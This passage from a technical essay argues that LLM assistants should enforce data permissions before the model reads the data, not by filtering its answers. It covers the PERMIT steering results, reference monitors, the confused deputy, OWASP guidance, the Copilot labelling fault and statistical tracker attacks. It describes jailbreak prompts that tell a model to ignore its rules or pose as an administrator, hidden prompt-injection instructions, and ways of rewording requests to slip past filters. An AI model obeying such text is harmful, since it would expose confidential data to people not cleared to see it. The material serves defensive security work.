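Each permission has its own W and b, and α sets the strength. If α is too small, the model reveals restricted details, and if it is too large, the model also omits details that the user is allowed to see.

The test used hospital documents, with four roles and four permission levels for each role. Restricted details were already in the model's input, so the model had to leave them out of its answers. Leakage is the share of answers that disclosed something restricted. F1 measures how accurately the answers gave the facts the user may see, so it means something different than in the database tests. ControlNet is an earlier steering method.

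| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: leakage, F1 | Qwen2.5 7B: leakage, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No permission rules | 96.8%, 85.3% | 97.0%, 77.3% |
| Rules in the prompt | 9.0%, 83.2% | 42.2%, 53.8% |
| ControlNet | 1.0%, 61.6% | 17.7%, 61.7% |
| PERMIT | 0.0%, 82.8% | 2.5%, 80.4% |

PERMIT nearly eliminated leakage. Its answers were about as useful on Llama as those produced by putting the rules in the prompt, and much more useful on Qwen. The "over 18%" F1 improvement that Sun and colleagues advertise is relative to ControlNet. They don't give a false denial rate, but compared with answers given without any rules, PERMIT's included about as many permitted facts on Llama and more on Qwen.

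A system with a measured leakage rate of 0.0% may still leak. If it leaks nothing in n independent tests, its true rate on such requests could be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. After 1,000 clean tests, that limit is 0.3%. The leakage rate also depends on the kind of request. When users told Llama to ignore its rules or pretended to be administrators, PERMIT leaked in 1.0% of cases, compared with 14.0% for rules in the prompt. The attackers in this test didn't adapt their wording to PERMIT.

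Neither team tested a model with more than 8 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues claim no formal guarantee of security, and they recommend PERMIT as an addition to existing access control rather than a replacement.

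## What access control requires and a filter lacks

Access control has to work against people who already have a login and want to see more than they should. The US Air Force faced this problem in the early 1970s, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It commissioned a study from a panel of experts, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out their requirements, which also make a good test for a filter.

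The panel worried most about a malicious user with legitimate access to the system, much as the sales representative has legitimate access to the assistant. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by any program to use data, a device or another program. The monitor looks up each attempt in a table with a row for each user or program s and a column for each resource o. If M(s, o) is the set of actions that s may perform on o, the monitor permits an action a only when

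a ∈ M(s, o).

For the sales representative and the bonus spreadsheet, M(s, o) is empty, so the monitor can deny the request without examining the question's wording or the spreadsheet's contents.

Anderson gives three requirements for the mechanism that performs this check:

1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. The system always invokes it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

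Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but this check didn't always run, because the system mostly suspended it while doing jobs for the program, such as input and output. Counting the operating system as part of the mechanism wouldn't help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify. Testers had also broken into it several times. Anderson thought every other commercial system was open to similar criticism.

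Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call the second requirement complete mediation. It covers every access to every object, including during start-up, maintenance and crash recovery. The system must also reliably identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder are wary of programs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since then.

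### Testing an output filter

A filter on the final answer doesn't meet the second requirement, because data can leave the model's input by other routes. That input may include, for example, the managers' bonuses, which the application retrieved under an account that can open every file.

| Where a bonus figure can go | How it gets there | Does the output filter check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The user's screen | The model includes it in the answer | Yes |
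| An outside service | The model includes it in a web search or an email | No |
| The audit log | The application records retrieved passages and tool results | No |
| The assistant's memory | The application saves notes for later conversations | Only if the figure later appears in an answer |

A support engineer allowed to open the log but not the spreadsheet could read the figure in the log. The developer can add a filter to each route, but has to find every route, and each new tool may add more. Saltzer and Schroeder describe protection as a wall around each object, with a guard at the only door. A permission check on the spreadsheet works this way, because a program must open the file before the figure can reach any of the four destinations.

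An assistant's memory can also retain information after a user loses permission to see it. Suppose a payroll clerk asks about bonuses in March, and the assistant saves the figures in a note. When the clerk moves to sales in April, the company removes the clerk's permission to open the bonus spreadsheet, but the note remains. An output filter would check any answer based on the note, but it would have to recognise the figures as confidential from the text alone.

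Whether a filter meets the tampering requirement depends on how it is built. Users of an assistant normally can't edit the filter's code. But if the filter is a language model, text that users have influenced can change its decision without anyone altering the filter. PRISM, the comment filter, lets users change the mechanism by design, because it adjusts its thresholds to each reader's reactions.

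Filters based on large models are also too big to verify. Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate permission checker in the tests by Jing and colleagues, has about 27 billion parameters, and nobody can read through them to establish what the model will do with every input. A few lines of code that block numbers from the bonus column are easy to verify, but the proof wouldn't cover paraphrases of those numbers.

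Testing can't prove that a filter is secure. By 1972, every known attempt by "tiger teams" to break into computer systems had succeeded. Anderson argued that even if a team found nothing, the system's security would still be unknown. Similarly, a filter that withstands every attack in a company's own tests may still fail against one that nobody tried.

The Anderson panel was more hopeful about systems that let users submit queries but not write programs. It thought existing machines could support a secure query system if the mechanism checked every reference to the database and users could only submit queries. A simple question-answering assistant comes close to this description, but an assistant that runs code or uses tools does not, because a user's message can set off a series of actions, much as a program would.

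### The same sentence from two documents

The assistant might draft the sentence "Regional managers will receive a bonus of £9,200 this year." If the figure appears only in the personnel spreadsheet, the sales representative shouldn't see it. If the company has announced it to all staff, there is no reason to withhold it. The sentence is the same in both cases, so a filter that processes only text can't distinguish them. This is the provenance problem. Without a record of which document a statement came from, the filter can't check whether the user was allowed to read that document.

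The filter receives the request x, the draft answer y and the role r. All three are identical in the two cases, so it must allow the answer with the same probability q in both. On pairs like this, its false permit rate is q and its false denial rate is 1 − q, which add up to 100%. A more capable model can't do better without more information. SudoBench's models faced the same limit when the software left out the field that determined the right answer.

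In practice, filters can catch much confidential text because it is recognisable, such as a salary table or a diagnosis. Some access rules also depend only on content. Saltzer and Schroeder mention a rule that allows access to all salaries under $15,000, which a program can apply by checking the number. But when permission is set for each document, a filter needs to know which document the text came from. For example, two project teams may hold similar contracts with the same client, and each may be barred from reading the other's. A filter checking a paragraph about payment terms may be unable to tell which team's contract it describes.

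The application could solve this by recording which documents the model read. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an early system, ADEPT, that tracked the classification of all the data used to create a file and gave the output the highest classification among them. For an assistant, the equivalent rule would show an answer to user u only if

D ⊆ R(u),

where D is the set of documents in the model's input and R(u) is the set that u may read. This rule separates the two bonus cases without examining the wording of the answer.

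The rule is also strict, because if the user may read only nine of ten retrieved documents, it blocks the answer even when the model used only those nine. The application could prompt the model to list the documents it used, but the list might be incomplete. The application should instead compare D with R(u) before passing any documents to the model, so that it can drop the forbidden document and answer from the rest.

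### How errors accumulate

With Qwen2.5-14B, ARBITER let through about 9% of forbidden questions, so ten independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%. Better filters delay the problem:

| False permit rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 9% | 61% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

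Saltzer and Schroeder suggest comparing the work needed to get past a control with the attacker's resources. In their example, a four-letter password has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. They thought this might be adequate against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a minor barrier to a computer that could try a million per second. Guessing the password would take about 228,000 attempts on average, while getting past a filter with a 9% false permit rate would take about 11 (1/0.09), if the attempts are independent.

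Someone who learns from each denial may need fewer attempts than this, but when attempts are not independent, the filter can also be harder to get past. If the filter is deterministic, asking the same question ten times achieves no more than asking once. Changing a few words may not help much either if the filter recognises the subject easily. Still, determined users find wordings that filters miss, and David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that there are infinite ways to rephrase an attack on a language model.

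The expected number of disclosures is the same whether or not the filter's errors are independent. If a company's staff make 200 unauthorized requests a month, and these resemble the requests in a test where the filter wrongly permitted 9%, it will permit about 18 of them. Most of the answers may go to people who asked only once, out of curiosity.

An access control list doesn't check how a request is worded, so the sales representative can't open the spreadsheet by rewording the request or repeating it. The list can contain mistakes, and an employee added by mistake will get in. But an administrator can find that mistake by reading the list, whereas nobody can list every wording that a filter will miss.

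A company can also limit the number of attempts. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack and the early failures may be visible. An application could suspend a user after several denials, but if the filter often denies legitimate requests, this would suspend honest employees too.

### The confused deputy

A filter on the answer also doesn't control whose permissions the assistant uses to get the data. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about a program that wrongly used its own permissions to carry out a user's request. It happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to files in its own directory,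 because it collected statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. When one user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the compiler's permission let it overwrite the records.

Hardy considers having the compiler check the file name, but finds no rule that works. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, and some might have legitimate access to the compiler's own directory. A rule that protected the billing file by name would miss other sensitive files, and someone would have to update it whenever the company added one. Patches to the general rules for opening files kept creating new security holes or breaking legitimate programs. The last time Hardy wrote out these rules, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

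The underlying problem was that the compiler had two sets of permissions, its own and the user's, and no way to specify which one a request relied on. Hardy's solution was a capability, which both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would have to supply a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing records wouldn't have one.

An assistant that searches under an account with broad access has the same problem as the compiler. The sales representative supplies a question instead of a file name, and the assistant opens the bonus spreadsheet with its own permissions. Filtering the answer, like checking the file name, looks for signs of trouble in the text and leaves the permissions unchanged. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* requires that any program running on a user's behalf, including the operating system,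 be limited to what that user may access. If the assistant's search ran with the representative's permissions, it couldn't open the spreadsheet.

This doesn't help when the user has permission and the malicious instructions come from someone else. In the earlier example of a personnel manager and a job application with a hidden instruction, the manager is allowed to see the salary table. In the NCSC's December 2025 post on this case, David C argues that developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but can only reduce the risk from an "inherently confusable" language model, and should beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

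David C puts more weight on deterministic limits on what the system can do than on keeping malicious text away from the model. The post cites a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The assistant would have only the applicant's privileges while reading the job application, so it couldn't open the salary table. The manager might have to look up salaries in a separate step, which is less convenient but prevents the hidden instruction from exposing them.

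### OWASP's advice on authorization

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a widely used list of the ten main security risks in language-model applications. One entry, *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. If a prompt that lists roles and permissions leaks, OWASP considers the application's reliance on the model for authorization a more serious problem than the leak. It says authorization checks "must not be delegated to the LLM", through the system prompt or otherwise, because they need to be deterministic and auditable. If an agent's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends several agents, each with only the privileges it needs.

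The same OWASP page recommends guardrails, and it prefers an independent system that inspects the output over instructions that tell the model how to behave. The two recommendations fit together if the guardrail looks for harmful or non-compliant content and ordinary code decides who may see which data. Taken literally, the page's advice also rules out using a language model as a guardrail that decides permissions.

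OWASP says language models are "not (currently)" suited to access decisions, which leaves room for progress. Qwen3.5-27B already made very few false permits, but an administrator still can't predict which requests it will wrongly permit, or trace its decisions to a rule in the way an auditor would want.

OWASP's next edition, published on August 4, 2026, widened the category on system prompts and renamed it "Hidden Context Exposure". According to the security-training company SecureFlag, the category covers everything the application puts in the model's input without showing it to the user, including retrieved text and tool descriptions. Developers should assume that users can discover this hidden content. On that assumption, the sales representative may be able to extract the bonus figures once the application has retrieved them.

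Prompt injection remains first on OWASP's top ten list of LLM risks, though it wouldn't have made the list on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes the low count to companies' efforts to prevent it, which mean fewer successful attacks become public. That is plausible, but it means the ranking relies heavily on practitioners' judgment. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP advises developers to assume that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail, and to limit what the model may do and what its outputs can reach. In OWASP's announcement (2026), the list's founder, Steve Wilson, says developers should assume that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and calls for enforceable controls on what it can access, decide and do.

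### The Copilot labelling fault

On January 21, 2026, customers reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat was summarising emails it was supposed to exclude. Companies can label an email "Confidential" and set a rule that keeps Copilot from using anything with that label. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office365ITPros, 2026) cites a February 3 advisory that attributed the problem to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders seemed unaffected. A fix was rolling out by February 10. Office365ITPros then tested the rule with a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny", and Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content.

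Microsoft said, in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, that the affected emails were ones the user had written and that the fault gave nobody access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". The details support this, since people can already read their own drafts and sent mail. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that Copilot could presumably read whole threads in those folders, which would include messages from other people. Those messages would already have been in the user's own mailbox, though. Neither ITPro nor Office365ITPros describes a case in which one user saw another's email.

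Microsoft also said that its data protection policies "remained intact". That is harder to accept, because the exclusion rule was one of those policies and Copilot processed the emails anyway.

The failure was in ordinary code, so the incident isn't evidence that classifiers are unreliable. It does fit Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about rules that exclude. They recommend denying access by default and listing who is allowed, because a mistake then usually locks out someone who complains, whereas a mistake in an exclusion rule lets information through and may go unnoticed in normal use. Office365ITPros thought Sent Items would have been an easy folder to test, and wondered whether the fault had been there from the start.

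When the exclusion rule failed, mailbox permissions still limited the damage. Copilot searches only what the signed-in user may open, so one employee's confidential drafts stayed out of another's answers. If Copilot had searched every mailbox under a single account and relied on labels to keep confidential emails private, the same bug could have shown a director's drafts to a sales representative.

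### If every control fails sometimes

Someone who favours filters could argue that it is unfair to reject them for being imperfect, because access control fails too. This argument has good support. Anderson found that no commercial system of the time met the panel's requirements. Saltzer and Schroeder write that no one knows how to build a system without flaws, and offer their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. Access lists also go out of date, and the Copilot fault was in deterministic code.

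A company shouldn't depend on a single control, and a filter can serve as the second one. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend requiring two keys where feasible, so that one accident or deception isn't enough to expose the information.

It doesn't establish that a filter can replace the permission check. When a permission check lets the wrong person in, the cause is a mistake in the code or the records, and correcting that mistake closes the gap however a request is worded. A filter with a 9% false permit rate lets through requests it should block even when it is working as designed. Retraining may lower the rate, but the company would have to measure it again and still wouldn't know which requests would wrongly get through.

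Saltzer and Schroeder made a similar distinction in 1975, between preventing accidents and providing security. Many computers then had features that prevented accidents well enough that anyone who got past them had probably done so on purpose, but the two thought it would be a mistake to claim that such systems provided any security. A filter can likewise keep the bonus figures from a representative who asks once and gives up, and its log can identify one who tries twenty wordings. But if the twentieth works, the log records the disclosure without preventing it.

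## What users can infer from answers that pass the filter

Suppose a team leader is allowed to see average pay for a group of staff but nobody's individual salary. The leader asks an assistant for the average salary in a team of five, and the answer is £60,000. The leader then asks for the average without Dana, which is £58,000. The five salaries total £300,000 (5 × £60,000) and the four without Dana's total £232,000 (4 × £58,000), so Dana earns the difference, £68,000.

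Both answers follow the company's rule, and neither contains Dana's salary. The filter g takes one request, one answer and a role, so it never compares the two averages. The leader may not have planned this, because anyone who checks a team's average each month can work out a newcomer's pay from the change if the others' pay stays the same.

### Statistical databases and the tracker

Researchers studied this problem in the 1970s, for databases that release totals and averages but keep individual records confidential. In *The Tracker*, Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979) use an invented college with 12 employees, where Dodd is the only female professor of computer science. The database can refuse questions about very small groups, but it also has to refuse questions about very large ones, because a user could otherwise subtract the total for the other 11 employees from the total for all 12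 to get Dodd's. With n records and a minimum group size of k, it therefore answers only questions about groups of k to n − k people, which is 2 to 10 people if k is 2.

Despite these limits, a user can work out the salary of Dodd, the only woman who is a computer science professor. The database permits questions about the total salary of all five women, which is $90,000, and of the four who are not computer science professors, which is $75,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

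That calculation needs a pair of groups chosen to isolate Dodd. Denning and colleagues show that a single group T, which they call a general tracker, can serve for everyone in the database if it has between 2k and n − 2k members. Let q be the total salary of a group. For any group C that is too small to ask about,

q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(everyone),

and the user can find q(everyone) by adding q(T) and q(not T). All the totals the user needs come from permitted questions. In the college, the seven men can serve as T, and Dodd's salary is 119 + 90 − 194 = 15, in thousands of dollars.

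A general tracker exists if the database has at least 4k records in at least 2k + 1 distinguishable classes, where k is the minimum group size. If k is 10, 40 employees in 21 classes are enough, and a mid-size company easily has 21 combinations of job and office.

An assistant makes such questions easier to ask, because the user can describe a group in plain English. *SAFENLIDB* (2025) includes 540 test conversations for language-model interfaces to databases. Users in these conversations try to infer protected data over several turns, whereas an earlier test set covered only single questions.

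Users can combine facts from prose answers, just as they can combine numbers, to infer restricted information. One permitted answer might mention that a regional manager is leaving in June, and another that only the Leeds office is recruiting a manager. Together, they suggest that the Leeds manager is leaving. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that this limits any filter that checks answers separately, because a user who knows how to combine permitted answers can reconstruct forbidden content.

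### What a refusal gives away

A refusal can reveal that the withheld information exists. In the Project Bunny test by Office365ITPros, Copilot withheld the content of an email but confirmed that the email existed and that someone had marked it as sensitive. Nothing leaked in the test, since the tester had written the email. But if an assistant searched every file under one account and replied this way, any employee could use it to check a rumour about a merger.

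The developer could have the assistant give the same reply, such as "I have nothing I can share on that", whether a document is forbidden or doesn't exist. The two cases would also have to match in other ways, such as response time.

When the filter gives the same reply whether a document is restricted or doesn't exist, a user with a good reason to read it can't tell whether to request access or keep looking. A payroll clerk whom the filter wrongly denies may conclude that the file doesn't exist, and won't report the error. The company then loses one of its main ways of finding false denials. It could limit uniform replies to subjects whose existence is secret, such as a merger, and explain its other refusals. Admitting that a payroll file exists reveals nothing, because everyone knows the company has one.

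A refusal can reveal more when it depends on the secret value. The University of Texas lecture *Query Auditing* includes an example by computer scientist Kobbi Nissim that combines a sum and a maximum. Suppose, with invented figures, that a user learns that three people's bonuses total £15,000 and then asks for the largest. If the largest is £5,000, all three must be £5,000, so a system that protects individual bonuses refuses to answer. If the largest is £8,000, the answer doesn't show who received it, so the system replies. A user who knows this rule can work out all three bonuses from the refusal.

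The remedy is to decide without using the secret. The system refuses whenever any set of bonuses consistent with the earlier answers would make the new answer too revealing. The user could have predicted that refusal, so it reveals nothing new. *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) gave this approach its name. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* applies the same idea to a person's age, and checks that an answer would be safe for every possible age instead of only the true one. This approach leads to more refusals. In the bonus example, the system now also has to withhold the maximum of £8,000.

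### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a stricter requirement, called noninterference, in 1982. It requires that the actions of one group of users have no effect on what a second group sees, as Purdue University's *Noninterference* lecture explains.

Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, expresses this as a comparison. Let α be everything that all users have done so far, in order. Let purge(α, v) be the same list after deleting the actions of everyone who must not affect user v. The system is secure if, for every action a that v takes next,

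output(α, a) = output(purge(α, v), a).

To reveal nothing about the managers' bonuses, the system must answer a sales representative's question the same way whether or not the personnel department has entered them. Because a language model's answers vary at random, this means that each possible reply must have the same probability in both cases.

Users can infer a secret even when the text doesn't state it. *Liquid Information Flow Control* (2016) describes a leak in EDAS, a system for managing academic conferences. Researchers could look up their submitted papers before the organisers announced decisions, and the page marked every undecided paper as awaiting notification. But it also listed a conference session for papers that the organisers had provisionally accepted, which revealed the decision. A filter searching for the word "accepted" would have missed this, because the word wasn't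 on the page.

A language model can reveal confidential information through ordinary advice. Suppose a sales representative asks for a good week to hold a team party, and the model has read a confidential plan for redundancies in May. If it suggests waiting until June, the reply is based on the plan even though it doesn't mention redundancies.

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) tested models playing a character in a scene that included events the character couldn't perceive, and found that these events influenced where the character searched for things. The researchers then replaced each hidden event with only what the character could observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away". Among open-weight models, the measured use of hidden facts fell from 60.7 percentage points to zero, while the use of permitted facts barely changed. When models had to filter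 the scene themselves, they also dropped permitted content. Their measured use of permitted speech fell by 28.6 points, and their use of permitted private messages fell by 41.2 points.

Models can also leak information through patterns too subtle for a reader to notice. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) told eight commercial models to keep a number secret. All eight refused direct requests for it, but their replies to harmless requests varied with the number. For two of the models, decoders trained separately on each model recovered every two-digit secret in the test from those replies alone.

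This is a laboratory result, and the decoder had to know the number's length. Open-ended requests revealed almost nothing, and two of the models leaked nothing measurable about numbers of four or more digits. The finding is still a problem for output filters, because the text they inspect contains no secret to remove. Stronger instructions don't necessarily help either. Claude Opus 4.6 leaked the most when given the most emphatic instruction to protect the number. Fairoze and colleagues conclude that a defence would need to make the model's output almost independent of the secret, but they don't know how to train a model to do that for secrets written in ordinary language.

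A filter that runs after the model has read forbidden data rarely achieves noninterference, because both the answers it lets through and its decisions to block can depend on that data. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves noninterference for a system whose protected output has a restricted form, and describes this as a property of the architecture, which a language model doesn't have automatically. The proof doesn't cover a freely written essay, even if a program has checked the action at the end of it.

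### Limits on judging text by its meaning

Some limits apply even to a single answer. Glukhov and colleagues start from Rice's theorem, which says that no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether its behavior has a given property, such as whether it ever deletes a file, unless all programs have that property or none do. A filter therefore can't always determine whether the code in a request or an answer is permissible. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has, but they point to malware detection, where judging what a program will do remains difficult in practice.

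Their second result covers texts of limited length and makes three assumptions:

1. The model can follow any instruction to re-express its answer in a reversible form.
2. The filter doesn't know which forms the user can convert back.
3. A forbidden text remains forbidden in any form the user can read.

Under these assumptions, a filter that judges answers by meaning must permit either every text or none. The first assumption may not hold exactly, because real models make mistakes when following complicated instructions, but a model with tools that run code comes closer to meeting it.

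*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful requests from harmless ones. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are messages that are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to open. A company would normally want a faster filter, because one as powerful as the model would be expensive and would raise the question of who checks the filter.

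The result for output filters is in one way stronger. For every model, Ball and colleagues can construct a second model and a definition of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. This holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. They accept that the model they construct to defeat input filters may behave in a contrived way, but note that cryptographic weaknesses have often seemed artificial until somebody exploited them.

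These theorems show that no filter of this kind can work for every model and every text. They don't give a failure rate for an ordinary office, which a company can estimate only by testing. They also don't apply to looking up whether the sales representative may open the bonus spreadsheet, because they concern judgments about content and the lookup requires none.

### Group sizes, session checks and query limits

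A minimum group size blocks the simplest questions, such as a request for the average pay of a group with one member. The minimum should be at least three, because in a group of two, either member can subtract their own salary from the total to find the other's. Raising it further gives only limited protection. Denning and colleagues found that severe limits can make a database useless for statistics without securing its records.

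A system can also check each new question against the answers it has already given. In the Dana example, it would give the first average and refuse the second. This addresses the actual problem, but *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure* reports that existing methods take a lot of computing time and storage. The refusals also need the precautions described above. Checking an assistant's answers is harder still because they are in prose, and a program would have to work out what each one disclosed.

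The check should cover the user's whole history, since a leader who got the first average on Monday can ask for the second in a new conversation on Tuesday. Even then, two colleagues could each ask one question and compare answers. Checking everyone's questions together would prevent that, but one person's harmless question could then cause the system to refuse another person's.

A limit on the number of questions is simple to build, but a user can work out Dana's salary with only two. With a general tracker, a user can find any forbidden total with at most six. A limit low enough to prevent this would make the assistant nearly useless, although a looser one could still slow down someone who wanted the salaries of the whole company.

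Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, show how leakage adds up. They measure how much more confident a user becomes in a forbidden conclusion. If each answer leaks at most ε on average, then k answers leak at most kε, plus an amount that depends on how the answers relate to one another. One way to guarantee the limit is to give the real answer only some of the time and otherwise return a blank. If the most revealing answer could leak L, the system gives the real answer with probability

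t = min(ε/L, 1).

With a limit of a tenth of L, users get one real answer in ten. This includes honest users, because the system can't tell who is asking in good faith. Glukhov and colleagues also prove a more general bound on how much honest users can learn from any system that limits leakage in this sense. The bound is tightest when the information they want is close to the information the system has to protect.

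### Adding noise

Rounding makes inference less precise. If the assistant rounds both averages to the nearest £1,000, Dana could earn anything from £63,500 to £72,500. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork introduced in 2006, adds random noise instead and gives a mathematical guarantee. Take two sets of records, A and B, that differ in one person's data. A method M is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

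P(M(A) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(B) ∈ S).

Strict noninterference would forbid releasing the team's average salary, because the average changes whenever Dana's salary does. Differential privacy lets her salary have a small, known influence on the result. When ε is 1, changing her salary can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely.

To see what this costs, suppose all salaries lie between zero and £100,000. Changing one salary then changes a group's total by at most £100,000. The standard method adds noise to the total with an average size of £100,000/ε, and the error in the average is that amount divided by the number of people. With ε = 1:

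| People in the group | Typical error in average pay |
|---|---|
| 5 | £20,000 |
| 50 | £2,000 |
| 500 | £200 |
| 5,000 | £20 |

The team leader would learn almost nothing about Dana, because subtracting the two noisy totals gives an estimate that is off by £150,000 on average. But the answer about the team of five would be useless too. Noise works much better for a large company publishing pay trends than for a manager with a small team.

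Each answer also weakens the protection. Two answers with ε = 1 have a combined ε of up to 2, so the system must eventually add more noise or stop answering. An earlier method by Denning computes statistics from random samples of the group. Its relative error also shrinks as groups get larger, while the effort needed to uncover an individual's data increases.

These methods work on numbers, but not on facts such as the reason an employee took sick leave. For pay, an ordinary program can compute the average and add noise before passing the result to the model, so the model has no exact figure to reveal.

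### Inference under ordinary access control

Access control doesn't prevent this kind of inference either. If the team leader has permission to run both averages in a spreadsheet, they can work out Dana's salary without the assistant. *Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) points out that access control mechanisms keep no history of the information they have already given out. *Data Security* (Denning and Denning) treats access control and inference control as separate safeguards.

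Users can also infer hidden data from related data they are allowed to see. If a company hides the salary column but shows each employee's pay grade, and its published pay scale gives one salary per grade, users can work out each salary. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* studies such dependencies and proposes a stronger standard, under which a query must reveal nothing about the sensitive data. The company would then have to hide the grades as well.

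Assistants built from several agents can combine data on a larger scale. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, describes two agents that read different datasets and a third that merges the results. Each step may be authorized, yet the merged answer may reveal something that neither dataset would reveal alone. Tallam finds no single mechanism that resolves this.

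Keeping forbidden records from the model still narrows what users can infer. If the model never receives the redundancy plan, its advice about the party can't depend on the plan. The sales representative might guess at redundancies from a hiring freeze that everyone knows about, but could do that without the assistant.

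## Enforcing permissions before the model reads the data

If the bonus figures never reach the model, the application doesn't have to filter them out of its output. To keep them out, a developer applies the sales representative's permissions wherever data can enter the model's input, including the document search, the database, the tools and anything the application saved from earlier conversations.

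### The bonus question with permissions applied

The representative logs in and asks what bonus the regional managers get. The application sends the sign-in token with the question to every service it calls, and each service uses the token to determine what the representative may read. In *Permissioned LLMs* (2025), Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues state this as a rule. A system outside the model maps the credentials of user u to a set of security domains S(u), such as "sales", and attaches that set to every question. The search may then use only passages from those domains, a restriction that holds only if users can't alter S(u).

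A typical document search splits files into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It converts the question too and returns the k closest passages. A permission-aware search for user u picks the k closest passages c from a smaller set:

{c : u ∈ ACL(c)}.

The bonus spreadsheet isn't in that set for the representative, so the model answers from what is, such as a published bonus policy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three ways to build such a search:

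| Method | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata filtering | Each passage carries access attributes, and the search checks them | A policy change can mean updating every passage |
| Separate namespaces | Each class of data has its own isolated part of the store | Duplicate passages, and many namespaces if permissions combine in many ways |
| Filtering after the search | The search returns everything, and a program drops forbidden passages before the model reads them | The store has already released the passages, so one bug can expose them |

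According to the book, the third method is not enough on its own. The book's example system, for insurance claims, filters by metadata, then applies a second filter, and keeps the most restricted data in a separate namespace. The second filter is most useful if it checks the current ACL, because the copy stored with each passage may be out of date. Filtering only after the search can also make answers worse. If nine of the ten closest passages are forbidden, the model gets only one, even if the store holds other relevant passages that the user is allowed to read.

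Some searches follow links, for example from a project to its manager and then to the manager's pay review. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists a method, Retrieval Pivot, that checks authorization at each link.

*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 118 papers on defending retrieval systems. Adaptive attackers, who adjust their questions to the defence, recovered protected information in 38% of the papers that measured copying in the answers and 4% of those that measured whether the system withheld unauthorized documents. Weak testing may explain part of the difference, since few of the papers used attackers who could ask follow-up questions. In the review's own test, a guard eliminated long word-for-word copying, but an attacker still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts with three questions.

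If the assistant queries a database, the database can apply permissions to rows and columns. If the model writes a query for the average bonus by region, the query fails because the representative can't read the bonus column. A row permission adds a condition, such as "region is North", to every query the representative runs. In the tests by Klisura and colleagues, a model had to work out from a written policy which columns a query could use. When the database enforces the permissions, a badly written query returns an error or fewer rows, but no forbidden data. Row permissions can make results misleading, though, because an average over the northern rows looks like a company-wide average unless the application tells the model which rows it covers.

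Tools should also run with the user's permissions, so that the assistant can't send a file the representative couldn't open. Even these may be too broad for an agent. Valente and Zalewski (2026) warn in *Beyond Zero* about giving agents all of a user's permissions, which often exceed what the user needs. A developer can instead allow an action only if both the user and the agent have permission for it. A travel-booking agent would then have no access to the accounts, even when it works for a finance director.

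Permission checks should also cover saved data. To save time, an application might store the answer it gave the head of personnel and reuse it when someone asks a similar question. If the store is shared, the representative sees the bonuses without a search. The developer can keep a separate cache and memory for each user, though fewer answers can then be reused. Because a user's permissions can change, each saved entry should also list its source documents, so that the application can recheck the user's access to them before the model reads the entry.

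### When someone else will read the answer

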